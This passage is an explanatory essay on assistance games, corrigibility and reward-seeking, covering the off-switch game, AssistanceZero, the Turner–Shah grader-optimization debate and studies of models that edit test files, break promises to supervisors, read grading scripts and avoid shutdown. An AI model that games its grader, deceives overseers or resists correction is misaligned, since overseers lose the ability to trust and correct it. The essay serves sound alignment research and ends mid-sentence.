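A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and out of reach. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it now, ask about the filling when she gets home, and then finish the pie. If the right pie is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0 and waiting subtracts 0.1, this plan yields 0.9, compared with a third for guessing.

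Rohin Shah gave this example, without the numbers, on the podcast TalkRL to explain *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper he wrote with colleagues. The paper contrasts two designs. In *reward learning*, one module infers what the human wants and a second module acts on that conclusion. In *assistance*, a single policy does both. A reward-learning robot can't form the crust-first plan, because it can ask Alice questions only in the learning stage and bake only in the acting stage that follows. It has to either guess what she wants now or wait until she gets home to start baking.

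Both designs can represent uncertainty about the reward. Shah's reward learner may pass on a probability distribution over reward functions, and the acting module then maximizes the average reward across them, with no prospect of learning more about which is correct.

An assistant can also skip most questions. Shah imagines a household robot that asks Alice when she likes to eat, then what colour she would paint her house, then where she would hide if aliens landed. Every answer reveals something about her preferences, so a module that only learns preferences has no reason to skip any of the questions. A policy that also plans can skip the one about aliens because the answer is unlikely to matter. An assistant can also learn by watching Alice and help before she finishes. If she starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl, while a reward learner would watch her make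 the whole pie and help with the next one.

Shah's claims concern optimal agents, and the paper does not try to build one. The claims are still relevant to a plan that some alignment researchers took seriously in the 2010s. The retrospective essay *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes the plan as inferring a reward function from a huge record of human behaviour, then training an AI to maximize it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) in 2016 partly to address the plan's flaws. Researchers now usually call CIRL problems assistance games.

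### Assistance as one decision problem

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) writes the shared reward of an assistance game as $R(s, a^H, a; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ is the human's action, $a$ is the assistant's action and $\theta$ is a parameter that describes what the human wants. The human follows a policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, while the assistant knows only the history of states and actions.

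For a fixed human policy, Shah and colleagues showed that the assistant's problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model of planning when part of the state is hidden. Here $\theta$ is the hidden part, and the human's behaviour is part of how the world responds. Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability the assistant gives to each $\theta$, $P$ the chance of moving to each next state and $\gamma$ the discount on later reward. The value of the best plan is then

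$$V(s,b)=\max_{a}\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\sum_{a^H}\pi_H(a^H\mid s,\theta)\Big[R(s,a^H,a;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a^H,a)\,V(s',b')\Big],$$

$$b'(\theta)\;\propto\; b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H\mid s,\theta).$$

The second line is Bayes' rule, so each human action makes the goals that would have prompted it more likely. Asking a question earns no reward by itself. Its value comes from $b'$, where the assistant knows more and can plan better.

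Once learning has ended, the planner in a reward-learning system uses the same distribution over reward functions, $b$, at every step. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent that can't learn more about its reward behaves exactly as it would if a single average reward function replaced the whole distribution. The planner therefore acts as if it were certain of the reward, however carefully the reward model measured its uncertainty.

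Exact solutions are feasible only for small problems because the assistant has to keep a probability for every reward function the human might have and update them all after each human action.

### The off switch

In the off-switch game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and let a human either approve it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0.

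Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 3 = 0.5$ on average. A human who knows the true value will approve the action only when it is worth +2, so deferring yields $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$. The robot gains 0.9 by leaving the switch alone, because the human blocks the action when it would do harm.

For a system that takes 0.5 as settled, deferring offers no such gain. If the system expects the human to approve anything worth more than 0, deferring also yields 0.5. If it has learned that people press the switch 30% of the time and treats the presses as noise, it values deferring at only $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$ and has a reason to disable the switch.

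Writing $U$ for the unknown value of the action, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a rational human gains

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}$$

by deferring instead of taking the better of its other two options. In the example the terms are 1.4, the gain over switching itself off, and 0.9, the gain over acting. $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad. This is the familiar result that free information never hurts a decision-maker. If the robot is certain of $U$, deferring is optimal only if the human never makes a mistake.

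### Mistakes, repetition and the cost of asking

If the human gives the wrong answer with probability $p$, deferring yields $1.4(1-p) - 0.9p = 1.4 - 2.3p$. This falls below 0.5 when $p$ exceeds about 0.39, so the robot still gains by deferring to someone who is wrong a third of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people err less often when more is at stake. The human approves the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\tau})$, where $\tau$ measures how erratic the human is. At $\tau = 1$, the human blocks the good action 12% of the time and allows the bad one 5% of the time, and deferring yields 1.19. Deferring stops being worthwhile at $\tau \approx 5.4$, where the two error rates are 41% and 36%. Sometimes an agent plainly should not defer. In their example, an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

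Repeating the game creates a more awkward problem. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines how well the result holds when the game changes slightly. ("Corrigible" describes an AI that cooperates with people who want to correct it or shut it down.) Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and the robot can take action $a$, worth −1, or action $b$, worth +1. It knows neither value. It proposes $a$, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that $a$ is not worth doing. But shutting down would give up 99 rounds in which $b$ might turn out well, so the optimal robot drops $a$, stays on and proposes $b$. The post fixes this by giving the human a third possible reply, "wait". If the human could have said "wait" but said "shut down", the robot can infer that nothing else is worth trying either.

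Asking also takes people's time. In the one-round example, the robot acts without asking if a question lowers the human's utility by more than 0.9. Short, simple proposals are easier to judge correctly but require more questions. The post imagines an assistant that checks whether it should shut down before it picks up each mug. An optimal assistant would ask less often, so it would sometimes do things that nobody had the chance to veto.

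Shutdown may therefore be a poor test of the difference between the designs. A co-author's comment under the post explains that the 2020 comparison did not list shutdown as an advantage because optimal policies under both designs would tend to avoid being switched off. The pie example supports the case for assistance better than shutdown does.

### When the robot has the wrong model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies robots that, unlike those discussed so far, misjudge their own uncertainty about the reward. In one game, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 if $\theta = 0$ and −50 if $\theta = 1$, with both values of $\theta$ equally likely. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has flipped a sign, so the robot calculates the risky action's value as +54 when it is actually −50.

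The faulty robot prefers the risky action whichever $\theta$ is true. It is still uncertain about $\theta$ and still listens to the human, but nothing the human could tell it would change its choice. The disaster happens in 5% of games and contributes −2.5 to the average. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however well the human plays. Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help.

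Hard-coding the robot to obey the switch works until the robot finds a route on which the human can't press it. Until then, the human can order the safe action and press the switch if the robot does something else, which yields $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. Carey tries rewarding the robot for shutting down, but then the sound robots shut down as well. Compensating the robot for whatever it would lose makes it indifferent between shutting down and continuing. It then avoids the detour if taking it would slightly reduce its reward, but still takes it if the reward would slightly increase.

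The agent's model of the human can be wrong, as well as its reward. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) note in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that the usual assumption that people choose near-optimally can fail when they are still finding out what they like. A robot that treats someone's first, exploratory choice as a settled preference will act on it confidently and fail to help.

A related objection, called *fully updated deference*, is that learning removes the uncertainty that made the robot defer. Suppose that after long observation the robot puts the chance of harm at 1% instead of 30%. Acting now yields 1.95 by its estimate, and deferring to a human with error rate $p$ yields $1.98 - 2.01p$. The robot will therefore overrule anyone who errs more than 1.5% of the time, whereas the threshold was 39% when it put the chance of harm at 30%.

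It is fair to reply that a robot which has really learned what people want no longer needs their permission, but the robot can't tell whether it has. If the true chance of harm is still 30% and the human errs 2% of the time, deferring would yield about 1.35 on average, while acting without asking yields 0.5. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a plain-language account of the dispute, describes an extreme case in which an AI plans to cover the universe in paperclips and is unsure only about humanity's favourite colour.

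Defenders of assistance games answer that the robot should consider more hypotheses, including several models of how people behave. This helps only with the mistakes someone has thought to include. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, also notes that too much uncertainty about the reward makes a system perform badly. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives more reason for optimism. The robots in its examples mostly fail by pausing or waiting for more information, and rarely carry out the plan the human vetoed. However, most of those robots have an accurate model of their situation, whereas Carey's robot does not and proceeds directly to the outcome worth −50.

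Carey concludes that a shutdown command should depend on one small verified module, not on a whole prior and reward function being right. This is an argument for keeping that module separate, not the reward model. Nayebi (2025) argues for more separation in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. Nayebi proves that no agent maximizing a single stream of reward can meet all five of a standard set of corrigibility criteria in every environment that offers a shutdown action, a way to rewrite its own reward and a catastrophic option. Nayebi instead proposes five separate objectives in strict order of priority (deference, access to the switch, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task), so that no amount of success at the task can compensate for a failure to defer.

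### Would a reward model that reports uncertainty be enough?

Engineers could keep the reward model separate and have it output a distribution instead of one number, for example by using an ensemble. Whether this restores the agent's reason to ask depends on how the planner uses the distribution. In the off-switch example, suppose a planner that expects to learn nothing treats being switched off as a random event with a 30% chance.

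| How the planner treats the uncertainty | Its value for acting | Its value for deferring | What it does | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the average | 0.5 | 0.35 | Acts | 0.5 |
| Takes the worst case | −3 | −2.1 | Switches itself off | 0 |
| Expects the human's answer to be informative | 0.5 | 1.4 | Defers | 1.4 |

The kind of pessimism that helps against overoptimization prevents the harm here only by making the agent abandon the task, and it gives the agent no reason to consult anyone.

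A rule such as "ask when the variance is high" comes closer, but variance measures how little the system knows, not whether knowing more would change what it does. If we add 5 to both outcomes, the action is worth +7 or +2. The variance stays the same, but the question is worthless because the robot should act either way. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) has a robot choose which questions to ask, and when, by how much value it expects to get from each one. That is the right quantity, and calculating it requires predicting what the robot would do after each possible answer.

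The pie task is harder still, because the robot has to start work before it can get an answer, and in a way that lets it use the answer later. Shah and colleagues considered a popular compromise in which the system alternates between, say, ten steps of learning and ten of acting. This doesn't work, because neither module takes the other into account. During each acting phase, the planner treats its current reward estimate as final, so it fills the pie with its best guess.

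A separate reward model could be enough if the system also had a model of how people's responses depend on what they want and a planner that accounted for how its own beliefs would change. Such a system solves the assistance problem, however many networks it uses. In the standard pipeline, the planner cannot take future learning into account, and putting reward learning and planning into one network would not by itself fix that.

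Shah distinguishes how engineers train a system from how it behaves afterwards, and notes that training on human feedback can produce a policy that acts like an assistant. If raters reward good clarifying questions, a policy can learn to ask them without representing a distribution over goals. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that training on single responses discourages such questions, because the benefit of a question tends to come only in the next turn.

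### AssistanceZero

Before 2025, most of the assistance games that researchers had solved were set in small grid worlds and had about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in a version of Minecraft, where an assistant that hasn't seen the plan helps a person build a house. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid with ten types of block, which allows more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns +1 and each incorrect one earns −1, whether the person or the assistant does it.

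The first attempt used PPO, the algorithm common in RLHF, to train a policy with memory end to end on the shared reward. The policy had to learn on its own to infer the goal, and it didn't. Much of the reward came from the human's actions, and even a sensible guess about a block often lost a point. The clearest signal early in training was that building is usually a mistake, so the policy learned to build almost nothing.

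AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the rules of the game and a way to tell who is winning. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the human will do, and the reward depends on a goal the assistant can't see. So Laidlaw and colleagues added two outputs to the network, which predict the goal and the human's next action. The search simulates the human's replies and, after each one, scores moves against the updated prediction of the goal.

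They tested the assistants on 1,000 houses not used in training, with a simulated human that imitated recorded players.

| Assistant | Actions by the human | Share of the goal built by the assistant | Share of the goal completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – | 70.8% |
| PPO with memory | 203 | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| Best PPO variant | 191 | 7.2% | 74.1% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27.0% | 79.8% |

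The end-to-end learner failed, while AssistanceZero, which separates prediction from action, succeeded. This is evidence against the idea that merging the two is what matters. AssistanceZero trains its predictions with their own loss, as one would train a reward model, but its search plans over those predictions as they change. Prediction alone was not enough, since adding a goal-prediction loss to the best PPO variant lowered the assistant's share from 7.2% to 2.8%. The trained policy did just as well without search during play, so the benefit of planning came from its use during training.

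To reduce the noise, the researchers rewarded the best PPO variant only for its own actions, a flaw that the table doesn't show. They warn that optimizing this reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because an assistant that gets credit only for its own blocks has an incentive to stop the human from placing any.

The assistants' performance depended heavily on the human model used in training. Simulated humans trained purely to maximize reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly, and assistants trained with them performed worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation with some planning. Those models drew on just 18 recorded sessions with five people, so building a usable human model took little data, at least for stacking blocks.

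Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several of AssistanceZero's behaviours resembled the ones claimed in theory. For example, if it built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

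These experiments don't compare assistance with RLHF. The imitator corresponds only to supervised fine-tuning, and Laidlaw and colleagues left out a full RLHF baseline because they saw no natural way to judge single moves such as a step to the left. More importantly, the assistant trained on the true reward, which was available because every simulated game came with an exact blueprint. No such blueprint exists for good medical advice. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest simulating users with one model and having another, which can see the user's task description, judge the finished conversation. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and less reason to fool the simulated user, but it would also be training against a learned judge, with the problems that brings.

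### Guarantees for repeated assistance

AssistanceZero comes with no proof that it finds a good policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with such a proof, for a simpler game that repeats $T$ times. In each round the human sees the current preference $\theta_t$ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward $r$ between 0 and 1. The two start with no common language, so the human's actions have to be useful in themselves and also serve as signals.

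The *assistance regret* compares the pair with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight:

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta_t\big).$$

With $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, the regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The average shortfall per round, measured against 63% of the best possible reward, therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the human and the assistant agree in advance on a code that maps sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the shortfall takes only four times as many rounds.

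Part of the difficulty is the number of possible policy pairs, which is $10^{20}$ with ten preferences and ten actions for each player. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share higher than 63%, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The other difficulty is coordination, because each player is learning while the other changes. In their solution, the human changes strategy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly.

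The human therefore has to follow an algorithm too, and work out what an ideal planner would have both players do. The assistant also observes the true reward after every round, which no deployed chatbot does. The sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant whose actions change what people want. The paper proves fundamental limits on what any assistant can learn when preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

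## Does a policy trained on scores come to pursue the scores?

AssistanceZero was trained on the true reward, so it could score well only by helping to build the right house. A policy trained on a reward model's scores for medical advice could come to aim either for sound advice or for whatever advice scores highest. These aims lead to different behaviour only when unsound advice would score higher, so an observer who hasn't seen such a case can't tell which aim the policy has.

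The use of a reward model in training doesn't settle which aim the policy has. In the simplest policy-gradient method, a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ as follows:

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta + \eta\,\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average score. The score enters only as a multiplier that makes the response more or less likely in future. The network doesn't receive the score as an input, and the formula doesn't require it to represent scores. A robot rewarded for picking up litter may simply become more disposed to pick up litter.

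Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, list several predictions that such training might lead a powerful AI to pursue reward for its own sake, act on a bundle of context-specific habits, or have almost any long-term goal. They point out that these predictions share one justification, that an AI with any of these motives would behave in ways that training reinforces. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and leads to high-scoring behaviour without extra reasoning steps, but adds that several similar goals share these advantages.

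### The case against wanting high evaluations

The alignment researcher Alex Turner calls an agent a *grader-optimizer* if its main or only aim is to get high evaluations. Turner argued against building such agents in several 2022 essays, including *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, which calls robust grading unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural.

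Suppose engineers want an AI to make diamonds. One part, the actor, proposes plans, and another part, the grader, predicts how many diamonds each plan would yield. The engineers succeed in giving the actor the single aim of finding plans that the grader rates as highly as possible. Turner starts from the premise that this actor aims for high ratings rather than diamonds, and will make diamonds only when that is the best way to get high ratings.

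The argument also requires that some plans get ratings they don't deserve. Turner considers a grader made of people who can think about a plan for 5,000 years before they answer. Even then, some long, strange sequence of actions would probably impair their thinking, and they would stop early and write down an enormous number. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was moderately smarter than the actor.

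Plans that the grader overrates may be rare, but an actor that wants the highest rating is searching for them. If it searches widely enough, it will almost certainly find one and prefer it to every honest plan, as with best-of-N sampling from a very large pool. This is an extreme form of the optimizer's curse, the tendency to overestimate the value of the option that looks best. The problem doesn't depend on the complexity of human values. Turner thinks it would also arise with a grader for planting flowers or moving a strawberry.

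The last premise is that an agent that wants diamonds has no incentive to fool the grader. Suppose plan A would yield 100 diamonds and get a rating of 100. Plan B would yield none, but it contains a text that makes the grader return a rating of ten million. An agent that understands all this and wants high ratings will choose B, while an agent that wants diamonds will choose A. The second agent will also try to keep its judgement from being distorted, because a mistake would lose it diamonds. Turner accepts that an adversary could still fool this agent.

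Turner thinks a high rating differs more than slightly from the intended goal. A fanatic who loves pink diamonds and one who loves white diamonds will both make diamonds however intelligent they become, but a sufficiently intelligent agent that wants high diamond ratings probably won't make diamonds.

A person can use ratings to make a decision without being a grader-optimizer. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is trying to have fun, and the rating is a means to that. A grader-optimizer also doesn't need the grader to be a separate component. Turner imagines a child who cares only about how its mother would rate its plans, and who predicts her ratings using a mental model of her. As the child gets smarter, it learns what biases her judgement and can exploit those biases without tampering with whatever produces the ratings.

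Merging the policy and the reward model into one network therefore wouldn't prevent grader-optimization by itself, because the merged network could still optimize for its own evaluations. Training with a separate reward model also doesn't inevitably lead to grader-optimization, and Turner doesn't object to using a grader during training to make an agent care about diamonds.

### Can good values go wrong in the same way?

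Rohin Shah agrees that an agent motivated by evaluations might trick the evaluator, and considers this an important argument. But Shah disputes that developers should therefore aim for agents with values of their own. In either design, people supply information about what is good, and some process uses it to shape what the AI does. That process can fail whether it produces a grader or a value.

A trainer who wants an AI to value diamonds might reward it for a plan that only put a picture of diamonds in front of the camera. The AI may then learn to value pictures of diamonds. Or the trainer might reinforce the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", which leads to diamonds at first, but years later the AI might cover the universe in clear quartz. Neither AI is trying to fool anyone, but each uses all its intelligence to pursue the wrong thing, and the result is as bad for its trainers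 as if it had fooled the grader.

Shah also rejects the premise that graders are hopeless, because a grader can have flaws as long as the actor can't find them. The grader could examine the finished plan, the reasoning behind it, and even the model's whole training history. It could also reject plans that would make the actor much smarter without improving the grader to match. An agent with values would need similar caution about changing itself, and Shah sees no reason why that caution would be easier to instil in such an agent.

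Turner objected that an actor and a grader work against each other, which wastes effort and is dangerous. Shah answers that a version of this conflict exists in any system that includes people. Suppose an AI that values diamonds finds a cheaper manufacturing process that leaves some impurities. It has to decide how impure a stone can be before it stops being a diamond. The pressure for efficiency pushes it towards the loosest definition it can accept, which may be looser than its makers intended.

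Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, makes the related point that the conflict is between the programmer and the AI. If their ideas of a diamond differ, the programmer may see the AI as exploiting a loophole when, by the AI's own standards, it has found a clever way to make diamonds. A description of the agent alone seems to show no conflict because it leaves out the programmer. Having the agent avoid misleading inputs doesn't solve this, because the agent judges what is misleading by its own standards.

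Byrnes also argues that Turner's objections apply mainly to simple graders that nobody updates, that don't account for warning signs such as a plan seeming "sketchy", and that must evaluate an enormous range of possible plans. A grader could compare each plan with a billion graded patterns and take a weighted average. Removing a few patterns would hardly change its grades, so agents with a grader can also be robust to small errors.

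Turner later attributed much of the disagreement with Byrnes to unclear writing and restated the definition. Grader-optimization means that the grader's output is the main or only thing the agent is optimizing, so not every process that involves a grader counts. Turner's essays had already responded to the point about updating graders by arguing that judging a plan may not be easier than making one when the plan's author knows how the judge works and has designed the plan to get past it.

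Turner replied to Shah that values don't have to be perfect, just as people love their mothers without having an exactly correct version of that love. If an AI lost one of the habits that make it favour diamonds, it would probably make somewhat fewer of them, whereas one badly overrated plan can ruin everything if an agent is searching for the highest rating. Shah answered that the danger is a mistaken value, such as one for pictures of diamonds, rather than a missing habit, and that the mistaken value would be directing the search.

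Turner and Shah are each partly right. Turner shows that an agent which wants high evaluations has a specific reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes. Shah and Byrnes do not deny this, and a better evaluator may remove the opportunity but doesn't remove the motive. But whether an agent with values is safer overall depends on how often training gives it a badly wrong value, and thought experiments about diamonds can't settle that. The two also address partly different questions, since Turner asks what motives developers should aim for, while Shah also asks how training would produce them.

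Shah and Turner's practical advice differs less than their argument suggests. Shah would use a robust grader to supervise training without trying to control which motives the model develops. Turner would also allow graders in training, and expected that using them wouldn't produce grader-optimizers, a prediction researchers can test.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that serves its developers and a model that serves its grader behave differently only when what the developers want differs from what the grader rewards. Telling a model in a prompt that they differ is an unreliable test, because a capable model may recognize the test and give the answer it thinks the testers prefer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed the models' beliefs through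 training.

The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that described an imaginary world. In one version, OpenAI's automatic code grader gave higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The other version reversed this. They trained one copy of a model on each version, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The documents described these preferences but never showed an AI acting on them.

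The conflict between the two parties was essential. In early trials with documents about a single party, models assumed that the others would agree with it. A model that wrote comprehensions after learning that the grader liked them might have been trying to please users. If $R$ is how often a model writes comprehensions, its preference for the grader $G$ over a rival $D$ is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(G \text{ for}, D \text{ against}) - \operatorname{logit} R(G \text{ against}, D \text{ for}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

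A positive $\Delta$ means that the model tends to follow the grader. The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

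They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that rewarded capabilities, before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the model's preference for the grader over each rival grew during the run. Its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so it wasn't simply becoming more responsive to the documents. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two.

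Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if those preferences were reversed. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Reversing the preferences changed the odds of breaking the promise by a factor of about 68 for the late checkpoint and about 2 for the early one. Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87% of the time, so it was already behaving like a model that expected a reward for finishing.

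Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to pass unit tests by editing the test files.

| Model | Behaviour measured | Shift towards the grader's preference |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early checkpoint | Breaking a promise | 16 points |
| o3, late checkpoint | Breaking a promise | 78 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, original | Writing comprehensions | 33 points |
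| gpt-oss-120b, trained to hack | Writing comprehensions | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, original | Writing comprehensions | 2 points |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to hack | Writing comprehensions | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests. A model that had learned only to edit tests would have had no reason to change how it builds lists, so the hacking models seem to have learned something broader about satisfying graders.

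This is strong evidence against the hope that training on scores leaves a model indifferent to where the scores come from. It doesn't show that these models are grader-optimizers in Turner's sense. A model might do what its grader favors because it wants high scores, or because it has some other goal and expects low scores to lead to retraining, and the method counts both as reward-seeking. The method also measures the grader's influence only against the rivals the researchers chose. In most of these tests, following the grader meant adopting a coding style that the grader was said to favor. Turner's worry is about an agent that goes further and searches for plans the grader wrongly rates highly. Some o3 checkpoints moved in that direction by looking for grading scripts and reading them.

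The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run. The researchers also had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so a model that showed no shift might still be a reward-seeker.

### Reasoning about reward without broader misconduct

The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its o3 checkpoints increasingly reasoned about monitoring and scoring that a task hadn't mentioned. OpenAI calls this *metagaming*. In some alignment tests, the model speculated about hidden evaluations and how they might be implemented. Metagaming rose even in tasks where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning didn't explain the increase.

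Later training, including safety training, had uneven effects on metagaming. In a test that gave the model an impossible programming task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% of samples to 58.3%. In a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model in the second test had stopped thinking about its graders or had only stopped writing about them.

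A model can represent its grader internally without mentioning it in writing. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of this in the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 in around 5% of the training episodes it sampled. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, suppressing the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is better evidence than a written remark because it shows that the representation contributed to the score.

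Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) found that models that learn to cheat can also become worse in other ways. Højmark and colleagues report that rewarding models for overt hacks made them misbehave more often on prompts unlike those in training. Telling a model during training that the hack is acceptable partly prevents this. The rewarded action is the same either way, so the harm seems to depend partly on whether the model treats the reward as approval of behavior it has learned that its developers don't want.

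OpenAI ran some of Anthropic's tests on its o3 checkpoints and found no misaligned behaviour, even though the checkpoints reasoned a great deal about reward. Successful hacking was very rare during that part of o3's training. The two companies' results are compatible if broad misconduct comes from being rewarded for cheating, and thinking about the grader isn't enough to cause it. They also suggest that "reward-seeking" and "misaligned after reward hacking" are different conditions, because wanting reward doesn't obviously explain bad behaviour where there is no reward to gain.

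### The same scores can teach different lessons

Parts of training other than the score might shape a policy's motives. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a forum post that Turner co-wrote, reports that a model can become more inclined to hack even when every outcome in its training data is labeled correctly. The researchers trained the model on answers it had given under one prompt as if it had given them under another. The model mentioned a test case in half of the reasoning traces in the data and stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, so it could learn to focus on tests even from correct answers. This supports Shah's side of the argument, because the model learned the wrong lesson despite perfect labels.

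Researchers can also use the technique in reverse. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, the model answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on those answers paired with prompts that permit it. This kept models from learning to flatter users, tailor code to faulty tests or overwrite the functions that evaluated them, even though the training signal still rewarded all three.

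Training details also affect when hacking takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They measured the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. Models that hacked more often before training didn't always reach that point sooner. Making more attempts per problem led models to reach it sooner, and so did working from easy problems to hard ones. With a better order for the same problems, training ran 96.6% longer before hacking took over. The study didn't examine why the models hacked, so it can't show whether they were pursuing high scores or had only learned a habit that earned them.

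Developers more often try to fix the rewards. After Claude models broke into outside systems during misconfigured security tests, Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic also warned that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

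### Does it matter that the grader is a separate reward model?

Most of this evidence comes from coding tasks that a program can check. A unit test is often a file that the model can read, and an attempt to exploit it either works or fails. A learned reward model usually runs outside the policy's environment, and its mistakes are spread across a large network. A policy might therefore find it harder to learn accurately what a reward model favours. Or it might learn a looser aim, such as sounding helpful, without ever representing a grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same model might use rules of thumb to please users in ordinary conversation and reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training.

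None of these experiments compares a separate reward model with a merged one. To do so, researchers could train three copies of one model on the same tasks. One copy would get its scores from a frozen reward model, another would grade its own answers, and the third would get its scores from an exact check. Each copy would then learn the opposing beliefs about its grader. If the self-grading copy responded to those beliefs as much as the copy with the reward model, the pursuit of scores would come from optimizing an evaluation, whether or not the evaluator is a separate model. If it responded less, that would be some evidence that separating the two models encourages the policy to treat the score as a goal.

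## What do actor-critic methods show about training two linked learners?

Since the 1980s, reinforcement learning researchers have also trained policies together with critics, another pair of linked learners like a policy and its reward model. The policy in this pair is called the *actor*. The critic estimates the *value* of a situation, meaning the total reward that will follow if the actor keeps behaving as it does now. Researchers have proved conditions under which the pair improves and measured how it fails.

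### How an actor and a critic learn

Suppose a critic predicts 3 units of reward from the present situation. The actor makes a move and receives 1 unit, and the critic predicts 4 more from the new situation. The move has turned out 2 units better than predicted. The actor therefore makes that move more likely, and the critic raises its estimate for the earlier situation. With $V$ for the critic's estimate, $\gamma$ for the discount on later reward and $\theta$ for the actor's parameters, one step is

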